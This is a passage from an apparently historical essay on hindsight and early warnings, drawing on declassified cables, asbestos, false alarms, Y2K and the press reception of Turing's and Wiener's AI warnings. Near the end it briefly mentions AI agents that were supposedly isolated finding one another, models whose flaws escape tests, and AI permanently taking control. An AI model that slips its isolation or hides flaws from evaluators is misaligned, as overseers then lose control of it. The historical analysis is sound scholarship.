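The researchers studied 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and officials sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians selected 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, for the official published record of American foreign policy. To estimate how important each cable had seemed to its senders, the researchers used 22 of the cables' original labels. The word "Cherokee", for example, marked a cable for the president or the secretary of state. Two historians gave each label a positive or negative weight, and a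 cable's score was the sum of its labels' weights.

Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. But across the whole collection, cables with the highest scores were only about four percentage points more likely to enter the official record than those with the lowest.

Four percentage points is a lot when the average cable had less than a 0.1% chance of being chosen by a historian. A cable with the highest score was about forty times as likely to be chosen as an average one. The diplomats' labels were informative, but important cables were so rare that historians still passed over most of the highly rated ones.

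A calculation with invented round numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the archive holds 2 million cables, of which historians later select 2,000. Suppose also that diplomats had a warning flag, far better than their real labels, that marked 80% of the cables historians would select and only 5% of the others.

- Selected cables with a flag: 0.80 × 2,000 = 1,600
- Other cables with a flag: 0.05 × 1,998,000 = 99,900
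- Share of flagged cables that historians select: 1,600 / 101,500 ≈ 1.6%

This flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16, which makes it nearly as strong evidence as the loose match in the invented example of the 500 essays. The prior odds are 1 to 999, so the flag raises them to only 16 to 999.

A historian who begins with the 2,000 selected cables finds that diplomats had flagged four out of five of them, so it seems obvious that the officials knew which cables would matter. Yet an official at the time who expected historians to care about a flagged cable would have been wrong about 98% of the time. An anthology of early warnings about AI gives the reader only the historian's view, because its editor begins with warnings that now look important.

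A computer model in the real study came close to this imaginary flag. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) reports that the model was tuned to discard 96% of the cables and kept 80% of those in the official record. At those rates, it would pass on about 78,000 of the 1.95 million cables, of which only about 1,400, or 1.8%, would be in the record. The model would greatly reduce an archivist's reading, but it would not help an official who needed to know which cable mattered.

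The researchers also compared the diplomats' score with that of a model designed to balance missed cables against wrongly marked ones. The model used each cable's full text and labels. They trained it on the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978 and tested it on their choices for 1979.

| Cables of 1979 | Marked by the diplomats' score | Marked by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Marked and later selected | 17 | 27 |
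| Marked but not selected | 753 | 173 |
| Selected but not marked | 151 | 141 |
| Share of marked cables that historians selected | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Share of selected cables that were marked | 10% | 16% |

The diplomats' score was wrong mostly because it marked too many cables. Matthew Connelly, the historian on the team, told Scientific American that people suffer from "a kind of narcissism of the present". The model marked fewer cables and was right more often, partly because it used each cable's subject as well as its secrecy and urgency. For example, it ranked a cable titled "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03%, although the cable had no urgent label and went to many readers.

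But the model still missed 141 of the 168 selected cables. One of the missed cables, which the model ranked among the least promising, belonged to a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. It looked like routine administration, and the collection had hardly anything else like it. Later historians saw it as a moment in the history of gay rights. Even a better reading in 1979 would not have revealed this, because the cable's importance came from later events and from what later historians wanted to know. Old papers on neural networks may have gained their importance in the same way.

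### How far the cables can be trusted as a test

The results depend on using the official record to measure importance. A few historians chose its contents, and they had no reason to print ten cables about one negotiation if two would do. Of the model's 200 choices, 173 were counted as mistakes, but Risi and colleagues found that 83 of these concerned the same subjects as cables it had correctly picked. If those 83 count as successes, 110 of the 200 choices were right, or 55%. The model would still have found only a small share of the important cables.

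Two features of the method probably made the predictions more accurate. Historians set the weights for the diplomats' score decades afterwards, so they may have given extra weight to the kinds of label that important cables turned out to have. The model also learned from selections that historians made long after 1979, which reflected later tastes that nobody could have known when the cables were new. Even with this help, the model missed five out of six.

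A cable also differs from an essay about the future, because a diplomat who labels a message urgent is asking someone to read it today, without making any claim about what historians will think. Good and Wiener made claims about the distant future and gave reasons for them, and the study is little evidence on whether such reasoning can be sound. It is much better evidence on whether a contemporary could have picked out the right text from the alarm it expressed, and it suggests that they mostly could not.

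The task also looks easier when fewer forgotten documents are included. When the researchers mixed the selected cables with an equal number of ordinary ones, the diplomats' score separated the two groups well, but its performance fell steadily as they added more ordinary cables. Readers who compare one famous warning with one famous dismissal, such as Wiener's article with Arthur Samuel's reply, face an easier version of the task because they leave out the forgotten documents.

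### Predictions about evidence that nobody has seen

Historians cannot forget how things turned out, but they still don't know much of what happened in the past. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) propose that historians use these gaps to test themselves. Before a closed archive opens, a historian would write down what its documents will show, how confident they are, and why. Others could check the claim once the archive opens. The team, which includes Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on expert forecasts, calls such a claim a *retrodiction*.

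They argue that historians already make retrodictions without admitting it. One historian concluded, without direct evidence of what followed, that Britain's First World War debts to the United States had stopped mattering by 1940, once Churchill and Roosevelt had become close. Documents later showed that the debts caused diplomatic tension for decades, and Britain has still not paid them.

Gill and colleagues describe four ways to make such claims testable. Historians could end an article with specific predictions about missing evidence, or publish their predictions before they visit an archive. They could also search older books for implicit predictions and check them against documents released since. The most ambitious plan is a tournament, in which organisers who have seen newly released documents ask many historians to predict the contents and then score the answers.

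The organisers of a tournament would record every prediction in advance and count the wrong ones as well as the right ones. This would also limit hindsight bias, because nobody could adjust a prediction after reading the document. Some bias would remain, since a historian who predicts what is in a file from 1965 still knows what happened in 1990, and may expect the file to foreshadow those events more clearly than it does. However, the historian would lose points for that error.

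The article is a proposal with no results, and nobody knows whether historians would score well. Gill and colleagues expect modest accuracy, because experts have mostly done poorly in tests of their forecasts of the future. In one project, social scientists predicted changes in things such as depression and political polarisation during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and they did no better than a sample of ordinary Americans. Some critics may say that historians should explain the past, not guess at it. Gill and colleagues answer that a strong explanation should have some predictive force, which seems right as long as the evidence eventually turns up, though many private papers never do.

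The method suits the history of AI. Someone who believes that Good's colleagues took his idea of an intelligence explosion seriously could predict how many of their unpublished letters from 1965 to 1970 mention it, then read the letters to check. A sceptic could predict a lower number.

### An experiment with old essays on AI

No published experiment seems to have tested how knowledge of later events changes people's reading of old essays on AI. The main difficulty is finding readers who don't know the outcome, since almost everyone has heard of chatbots. Fischhoff avoided this problem by choosing an obscure war. An experimenter could similarly use obscure claims, such as Good's suggestion that builders would link artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters, or Bill Joy's prediction that molecular electronics would soon be very profitable.

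An experiment could test whether hindsight affects how people read old predictions. Volunteers would read old texts, including forgotten essays, with names and famous phrases removed. The experimenter would randomly tell some volunteers that a prediction had come true, some that it had failed, and the rest nothing about the outcome. Each volunteer would estimate the probability that an informed reader would have given the prediction in the year of publication, and mark the sentences that mattered most. The experimenter would exclude anyone who had recognised a text, and correct the false reports at the end. If hindsight has an effect, volunteers who were told that a prediction came true should give higher estimates and mark more of the sentences that fit that outcome.

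Half the volunteers should read whole essays and half only the usual extracts, to show whether reading the rest of the text reduces hindsight bias. *Cultural Interpretations of Global Information?*, a partial model for this test, gave people in six countries one of two versions of a Wikipedia article and then measured their hindsight bias.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as big as the one Chen and colleagues found, such a study would need about 44 people in each group. For an effect as small as the Brazilian one, it would need about 1,090 in each. A language model trained only on texts from before 1970 might serve as an additional reader, since those texts would not include the outcome.

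Researchers can study hindsight about the intelligence explosion without giving anyone false reports, because its outcome is still open. They could ask several thousand people now how likely Good's argument makes an explosion seem, store the answers, and ask the same people to recall them once the outcome is clear. They should also record how strongly each person already believes that an explosion has begun, since Fischhoff's false outcomes affected people's judgments as much as the true one did.

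## Warnings and false alarms about other technologies

Nobody can yet judge the gravest warnings about AI, but we know the outcomes of earlier warnings about asbestos, the ozone layer and the famines forecast for the 1970s. A correct warning can go unheeded for decades. It is harder to say how many warnings are false alarms, partly because people sometimes act on a warning and prevent the harm.

### A hundred years of asbestos

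The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects 14 histories of hazards, including radiation, asbestos and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The agency asked each author when the first credible scientific warning had appeared, what authorities and others did about it, what resulted from their action or inaction, and what could be learned. It also wanted conclusions based on "the spirit of the times" and not on hindsight.

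That is difficult, as Baruch Fischhoff's experiments showed. The agency had chosen well-known hazards, so the authors knew the warnings were right and worked backwards to find the first one. Many had also taken part in the events. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it. The agency disclosed this and explained that it had approached them because they had already studied their cases in depth.

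Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* dates the first warning about the material to 1898, 19 years after mining began in Canada. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos work had injured people's lungs. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles like glass.

A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old man with diseased lungs who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories now took more trouble over dust, so the disease was less likely. Nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers, and the inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked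 in asbestos textile factories.

British officials looked at asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to act. By 1918, however, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Britain introduced rules on asbestos dust in 1931, after a study of 363 workers found the lung disease asbestosis in a quarter of them, and in two-thirds of those who had worked for 20 years or more. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. In 1998 Britain decided to ban white asbestos, the last type in use.

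By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, and researchers expected 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers in western Europe over the next 35 years. Substantial compensation also came late. For decades, one large manufacturer paid £1 a week to the widows of workers with asbestosis. In 2000, the family of a surgeon, who as a student had breathed in asbestos in the tunnels under a London hospital, received £1.15 million.

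*Too little too late*, an article on the 1931 rules, reports broad agreement among historians that regulation came long after people understood the hazard. But the hundred years from warning to ban overstate the delay for cancer, because Deane warned only of injured lungs. Doctors first linked asbestos to lung cancer in the 1930s. The link to mesothelioma, a cancer that a few months' exposure can cause, became clear in 1960, when researchers in South Africa traced 45 of 47 cases to asbestos. The delay between that finding and the ban was 38 years. Asbestos work was only one of four dusty trades that Deane singled out in 1898. Measuring the inspectors' foresight would require knowing what became of the other three, and of every other hazard in their annual reports.

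Gee and Greenberg describe one cause of delay, the "latency lacuna", that does not depend on anyone's negligence. Lung cancer from asbestos takes 20 to 25 years to appear. By the time a study can detect it, factories have usually improved their dust control, so the results describe conditions that no longer exist. Nobody can measure the risk of the new conditions for another 20 years, and by then those conditions will have changed too.

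### Four false alarms out of 88

The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume included only hazards that had proved real. The agency had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, and they pointed to a book with about 25 of them. When the agency invited them to present the strongest half-dozen, they declined. The agency tried to supply the missing examples in its second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

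*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, examined 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. It used the method from an earlier study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). A case counted as a false alarm only if authorities had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, such as a ban or a compulsory label, and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. The counts in the table are totals from Hansen and Tickner's list.

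| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Authorities took no measures | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

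All four false alarms were American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture expected southern corn leaf blight to destroy much of the maize harvest, so it had more maize planted. In 1977 the government required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats. The mechanism apparently does not matter in humans. From the late 1960s to the early 1980s the Food and Drug Administration approved no new uses of food irradiation, which kills germs. Later reviews found it safe for consumers.

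The fourth false alarm was the most expensive. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza, similar to the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. Three theories about the timing of epidemics suggested that a big one was due. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, and 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was several times as common among vaccinated people. The programme cost the federal government over $100 million, and claims for damages probably cost about as much again.

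Hansen and Tickner do not think that Ford's decision was obviously wrong given the science of the day. A warning can be reasonable and still be a false alarm. But one member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed this, because others feared that distribution would take too long. The maize case is also ambiguous. The blight came back, as the department had expected, but did less damage, probably because of the weather.

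Hansen and Tickner upheld four of the 88 accusations of false alarm, or 4.5%, but this doesn't measure how often warnings prove false. They found their cases by searching for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and by interviewing experts, and a few books supplied most of the list. The list would therefore omit warnings that nobody disputed and needless rules that nobody complained about. If the critics had found every false alarm, four would be 0.4% of the warnings if authorities had acted on 1,000 in the period, and 20% if they had acted on 20. To estimate the true rate, someone would have to list all the warnings and examine a random sample.

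Even the share of accusations depends on the criteria. The scare about the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, since large studies found no link to autism, but Hansen and Tickner exclude it because no government restricted the vaccine. One of the 11 cases in that row concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that injured many women. If the other ten were false alarms, and all 32 undecided cases also turned out to be, there would be 46 false alarms among the 88 cases, or 52%.

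### The dispute over the criteria

The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, made this objection in a comment on the Cambridge Network website. It argued that the definition rules out most candidates in advance, since a scare that campaigners are still spreading cannot count until a government has acted on it. The group also considered the European Environment Agency too political to judge, and quoted the preface, in which the agency's director deplored "corrosive pathologies of inequality". The objection to the definition is sound, but the group was careless with the list and wrongly complained that it classed the MMR scare as undecided.

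Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of the study but argued that its criteria label many uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. If he is right, some of the 28 risks classed as real belong among the undecided cases or the false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner defend their narrow definition by saying that they wanted to know whether precaution leads to too much regulation, and an alarm that leads to no regulation cannot help answer that. This justifies the definition for their question, but not for finding out how often warnings are wrong. They defend the level of confidence they require by arguing that regulators usually demand similarly strong evidence before they act. They also point out that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed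 only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. This second point works partly against them, because if scientists almost never declare anything harmless, few false alarms will be counted, however many there are.

In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the first volume, Maynard asked how anybody could recognise a needless precaution. A company may abandon a useful drug because of worrying laboratory results, and then nobody will learn whether the drug would have harmed anyone. Saccharin escaped this problem only because people went on using and studying it.

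Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they remain confident that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored hazards. The evidence does not support that comparison, because the agency chose its histories of ignored hazards because the hazards were real, while the 88 cases came from critics. The study does show that accusations of false alarm are unreliable, since the critics' list included acid rain, mercury in fish, and second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer.

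### Famine and nuclear war

Some famous warnings made predictions that did not come true. Paul Ehrlich, an American biologist, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate.

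Famines killed people in the 1970s, in Bangladesh and Ethiopia among other places, but the deaths were in the millions at most, and the world death rate fell. Ehrlich explicitly said that his three disaster scenarios were not predictions, so it would be unfair to count them as failed forecasts, but his opening page has no such qualification.

Ehrlich's own words rule out the defence that his warning helped to prevent the famines, because he had said that no programme begun then could prevent them. Farmers were already planting the new high-yielding varieties of wheat that did much to prevent them, and India's wheat harvest grew by more than half between 1965 and 1970. Ehrlich did have reason to worry in 1968, since India had needed large shipments of American grain after the droughts of the mid-1960s. The famine might fairly be called a near miss, but his forecast was still wrong by a factor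 of about a hundred.

In March 1963, five months after the Cuban missile crisis, the British philosopher and anti-nuclear weapons campaigner Bertrand Russell told *Playboy* that the human race might well become extinct before the end of the century. Speaking "as a mathematician", he put the odds at about three to one against survival. He was especially worried about an accidental war.

Russell's odds of three to one against human survival to 2000 are a probability of 75%, so one survival cannot refute them. Spread evenly over the 37 years, that is a risk of 3.7% a year. If the true risk was 1% a year, the chance of surviving was 69% (0.99^37), compared with 25% on Russell's odds. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by a little under three to one, which is modest evidence against his estimate. But if he had been right, nobody would be alive to mark his forecast as correct, so anyone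 who looks through old forecasts of human extinction will find only failures. Philosophers disagree about how far this weakens survival as evidence.

Near misses are useful evidence here because people survive to count them. In November 1979 a training program made American screens show a large Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned. Both were accidents of the general kind Russell feared. To use invented numbers, if five such incidents each had an independent 10% chance of leading to war, the chance that at least one would do so was 41% (1 − 0.9^5). Nobody knows the real chance per incident. People caught the errors, so the incidents are also evidence that the safeguards worked. A near miss for nuclear war is not necessarily a near miss for extinction, since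 many people might survive such a war.

A near miss can support the reasons behind a failed forecast without making the forecast correct. These accidents support Russell's reasons but give little support to his odds. A near miss should also count only if people can judge how close the harm came without relying on the warning itself, since a reader who already believes the warning can interpret almost any event as a near miss.

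### When a warning prevents the harm

A warning that leads people to prevent harm can look like a false alarm. Suppose that harm never follows a false alarm, but follows 80% of true warnings if nobody acts. If nobody acts and no harm occurs, that is fairly strong evidence of a false alarm, because the same outcome would follow only 20% of true warnings, a likelihood ratio of 5 to 1. If people do act, and this reduces the chance of harm after a true warning to 10%, then no harm occurs after 90% of true warnings. The ratio falls to about 1.1 to 1, so the absence of harm is almost no evidence that the warning was false.

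The damage to the ozone layer shows how other evidence can take its place. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere, and that the chlorine would destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1977, before anyone had reported a hole in the ozone layer. Joseph Farman and his colleagues reported one over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in Montreal two years later to limit the gases.

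Some of the harm did occur, and that alone makes "false alarm" hard to defend, although a 1994 book still listed the ozone layer as a scare. CHE (2013), an American environmental health network, cites a United Nations estimate that people prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. These figures come from models, because nobody can count cancers that did not happen, but scientists can test what goes into the models. They have measured the chemical reactions in laboratories and the chlorine in the atmosphere, which has declined since the treaty. Molina and Rowland had the general mechanism right, though the ozone hole surprised chemists, who had expected a slower and more even loss.

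It is less clear whether the warnings about Y2K were a false alarm. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in 1971. By the late 1990s some people were predicting that power grids and banks would fail. The US Department of Commerce estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on repairs and preparations. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people soon suggested Y2K to the European Environment Agency as a possible false alarm.

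One way to test this is to look at countries that did less. Italy and Russia, for example, started late and spent much less, yet also had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin used such comparisons to argue that much of the spending was unnecessary. The comparisons are suggestive, but the countries that prepared least often depended less on old computer systems. They also received corrected software that others had paid for.

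Y2K also allowed a more direct test, because engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch what happened. Some programs failed, and a few faults survived into 2000. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. The fault was therefore real, and repairs prevented many errors. Whether they prevented a general breakdown is much more doubtful, since tests of single programs cannot show how failures would have spread. It is probably fair to call the most extreme predictions false alarms, but not the warning that programmers gave.

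### A novel and the atomic bomb

A warning may also help bring about what it describes. The usual example is H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which scientists learn to release atomic energy and a world war destroys the great cities with "atomic bombs". Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, had read the novel.

In the account he dictated in 1960, Szilard gave the novel's warning a smaller role in his invention than the legend does. He read the novel in Berlin in 1932 and it made a great impression on him, but he regarded it as fiction and it did not start him thinking about whether such things could happen. He began to think about that in September 1933, after reading a newspaper report of a speech by Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, who had dismissed talk of atomic energy on an industrial scale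 as "moonshine". This annoyed Szilard, and while crossing a London street he realised that an element which absorbed one neutron and released two could sustain a chain reaction.

Szilard patented the idea of a chain reaction but assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Explaining this decision nearly thirty years later, he said he knew what a chain reaction would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells". He may have overstated Wells's influence in hindsight, but he was thinking about Wells in 1934, when he sent pages of Wells's novel to an industrialist and suggested in the letter that the writers' forecast might prove more accurate than the scientists'.

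The novel's success as a forecast is easy to exaggerate. Szilard was impressed that Wells had dated the discovery of artificial radioactivity to 1933, which Szilard remembered as the true year, but Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie made the discovery in January 1934. Wells set his atomic war in 1956, but wrote in a later preface that "1956—or for that matter 2056" might be none too late for the release of atomic energy. His bombs go on exploding for weeks and do not work by chain reaction. He took the idea that atoms store vast amounts of energy from the chemist Frederick Soddy, and dedicated the novel to Soddy's book.

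In 1939, after German chemists had split uranium, Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to warn him that atomic bombs were possible and that Germany might be working on them. The letter led the American government to start looking into uranium, so it has a stronger claim than Wells's warning to have brought about the bomb. It was correct about the physics but a false alarm about Germany, which turned out to be nowhere near a bomb. The United States heeded the warning and built one. Even so, the letter was probably not decisive. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, independently worked out that a bomb was feasible, and their calculation did much to turn the American project into a serious one. Wells may have affected how Szilard behaved, but there is little reason to think that the bomb depended on his novel.

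### Where AI resembles these cases

The latency lacuna also applies to AI, but over a shorter period. Companies replace their models within months, so by the time investigators understand how one model misbehaves, it may no longer be in use. The developer can then say, as asbestos manufacturers did, that conditions have improved, and sometimes this will be true.

Murray's 1906 evidence shows the risk of relying on such assurances. He thought the disease had become less likely because he had heard that factories were taking more care to control dust. Outsiders who hear that a developer has improved its safeguards likewise need to find out whether the safeguards work. Even then, a model that behaves well in tests may have problems that the tests can't detect.

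A warning that a rival may build a dangerous technology first, like the letter of 1939, gives people a reason to build it themselves, and that reason is just as persuasive if the rival is actually far behind. Some AI-risk writing drew readers into building AI, much as Szilard's fear of a bomb led him to work on one.

Other features of these cases do not apply to AI. Asbestos killed people one at a time, and the survivors could count the dead and change the rules. If AI systems took control from people permanently, nobody could do the same, so the forecast would be like Russell's. Much of the argument will then depend on near misses. Judging them requires a scale, which Ajeya Cotra lacked when she assessed the attack on Hugging Face.

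The Y2K problem had a fixed deadline, a known cause and a remedy that any competent programmer could apply. CFC manufacturers could switch to substitutes. None of this holds for the worst outcomes people fear from AI. A false alarm about AI could also do more harm than a label on saccharin. A long halt to AI development could delay medical treatments and other benefits, and, as with Maynard's abandoned drugs, people might never learn what they had lost. The committee member's suggestion in 1976 has some appeal for this reason. Governments and companies could prepare safeguards and agree on what evidence would lead them to act, though this works only if the danger develops slowly enough for them to react.

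Much as programmers could set the clock forward, evaluators can remove a safeguard in a closed test and watch whether the model does what the warning predicted. If they record the prediction beforehand, a later period without incidents will be easier to interpret. But such a test covers one model and one kind of failure, and it can miss harms that arise only when many systems interact, as happened when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found one another.

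## Who noticed the warnings, and how old essays return to the press

Newspapers were calling computers brains before Alan Turing or Norbert Wiener had told the public to worry about them. In February 1946 the US War Department showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic calculator in Philadelphia. It could calculate a shell's path in 20 seconds, while the shell took 30 to land. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, studied the headlines of 43 newspaper and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947. Journalists called the machine a magic brain, a wizard and a mathematical Frankenstein, and Martin mentions only two articles that were straightforward and unsensational. Her sample comes from papers that two computer inventors kept, so it may not be typical.

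The physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tested ENIAC, wrote to The Times of London in November 1946 to object to the phrase "electronic brain", but the British press went on using it. The public therefore had an alarming picture of computers before it had heard the argument behind the warnings.

### Sixteen days in June 1949

On 9 June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon at Manchester, told an audience in London that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". The Times reported this the next morning under the headline "No Mind For Mechanical Man". *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) recounts how a reporter then asked Turing for a reply, which The Times printed on 11 June. Turing said he did not see why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect "and eventually compete on equal terms". He added that the comparison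 with sonnets was a little unfair, since another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet.

Three days later *The Times* printed a letter from Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, who urged responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He warned that people might have to guard against hostile machines, as Samuel Butler's Erewhonians had, and wondered how many of the country's rulers shared Turing's opinions. On 25 June the *British Medical Journal* published Jefferson's lecture with an editorial that got Turing's initials wrong and suggested that he probably "did not mean this to be taken too seriously". In the same issue Max Newman, who had brought Turing to Manchester, tried to calm the debate with a note on what the machines could really do.

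In this exchange Turing was defending his machines, and the warning came from a monk who had taken it from Butler. Turing's own remarks about machines taking control came two years later, on the radio. His last defence of machine intelligence in the media was a broadcast with Jefferson in January 1952. Half a century later the philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the radio remarks as "comic-strip stuff".

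Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges writes in *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* that the prospect of AI was an issue for the general public from the start. That seems right, but the public mostly debated whether machines could think, and only a few letter-writers and editors asked what would follow if they could. The newspaper controversy came before Turing's famous 1950 paper and contributed to it. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, argues that Jefferson's lecture and two seminars in Manchester later that year led Turing to write the paper and propose his test.

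### Wiener's audience

Wiener tried much harder than Turing to reach the public. In 1949 Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of The New York Times, asked him to describe what "the ultimate machine age" would be like. Markel rejected two drafts, then asked for another copy of the first so that he could combine them. Wiener declined. *Norbert Wiener* (dusan, 2013) reports that the essay lay in an archive at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until an independent scholar, Anders Fernstedt, found it in December 2012. Hardly anyone had the chance to read it in 1949, so the public could not have ignored it. The essay clearly states the problem of giving machines the right goals, which is that they will do what people ask, "and not what we ought to ask them to do".

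Ten years later he published easily, and newspapers covered his 1960 article in *Science*. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces newspaper clippings from the period. One headline reads "Machines That Think Held Evil". Another, from 1960, reports the response: "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World".

By 1961 the idea that machines might defy their makers was familiar enough for Felicia Lamport to make fun of it in verse. Her poem, quoted in Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004), has thinking machines rebel until scientists fear "they'll make mincemeat of Wieners". In November 1962 an electrical engineer and a psychologist took up Wiener's concern in a *Science* article, excerpted by History of Information. Wiener's last book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), was widely read and reviewed, and won a National Book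 Award after his death.

*Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with Wiener published in U.S. News & World Report on 24 February 1964, probably reached the largest audience. Asked whether computers might get the upper hand, Wiener said there was definitely a danger, but that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". He said that if people let machines become smarter than themselves, it would be "suicide", not murder. On whether machines could learn more than people, he said, "Certainly not now and certainly not for a long time, if ever." He thought people were using computers intelligently in about 10% of cases.

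The magazine also asked Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at the same institute as Wiener, whether anyone should halt computer technology before it was too late. Fano answered that "You can never stop these things", any more than you can stop a river, but that people could build dams. So a mass magazine was already discussing a halt to the technology in 1964. Ironic Sans' *Norbert Wiener's Magazines* recounts the discovery of Wiener's own copy in the attic of his former summer home. It also mentions another forecast from the same issue, in which a sociologist assured readers that the excitement about the Beatles would go away, as fads do.

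Press, industry and other scientists all responded to Wiener's warning, but most of the response concerned jobs. Hong reports that American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. People could see and argue about the effect on employment. According to the historian Yood, whose research Penn State describes, cartoons of the period joked about electronic brains replacing office workers, and the business-machine industry ran a publicity campaign, including testimony before Congress, to dispel the fear. Manufacturers had a strong reason to answer that complaint, but nobody had a similar reason to keep discussing what would happen if a machine pursued the wrong purpose, since no machine could yet pursue much of a purpose. The fear of machines in control survived mainly in films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *Colossus* (1970).

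### Counting the coverage

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) measured how often The New York Times wrote about AI between January 1986 and mid-2016. From more than 3 million articles, they extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three people to rate how optimistic each paragraph was about AI and note any specific hopes and fears from a list that appeared in it.

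Coverage fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. But there were only 231 such mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Some of those are probably errors, because a mention counted if even one reader marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. At the same error rate, about 187 of the 231 mentions would be genuine.

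A search of the short abstracts that The New York Times keeps for its older articles found only 40 from 1956 to 1986 that mention AI, the first from 1977, and 247 that mention robots. Journalists who covered Wiener wrote about electronic brains, automation and cybernetics, so a search for "artificial intelligence" misses their articles. It would also miss the 1964 interview, even if the newspaper had published it. Readers of the 1960s may therefore have heard of the danger even though no abstract from that decade mentions AI.

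Fast and Horvitz say the cause of the rise after 2009 is unclear, but they mention that it followed the revival of neural networks and a front-page newspaper story about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where computer scientists had discussed the long-term future of AI. Horvitz had convened that meeting. One of the passages they quote to illustrate the growing fear of lost control comes from that story and describes scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI. This doesn't make the measurement wrong, but it shows that a meeting of specialists can produce some of the public concern that one of them later measures.

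To test whether the trend extended beyond one newspaper, they trained a program on their labelled paragraphs and ran it on posts about AI from 2010 to 2015 on the discussion site Reddit. The share of posts about loss of control followed much the same trend. Reddit's users at that time were not typical of the public either.

### What moved opinion after 2016

Opinion polls provide further evidence, although they measure how people answer questions, not what they read. Monmouth University found in 2015 that 44% of Americans were worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the figure was 55%.

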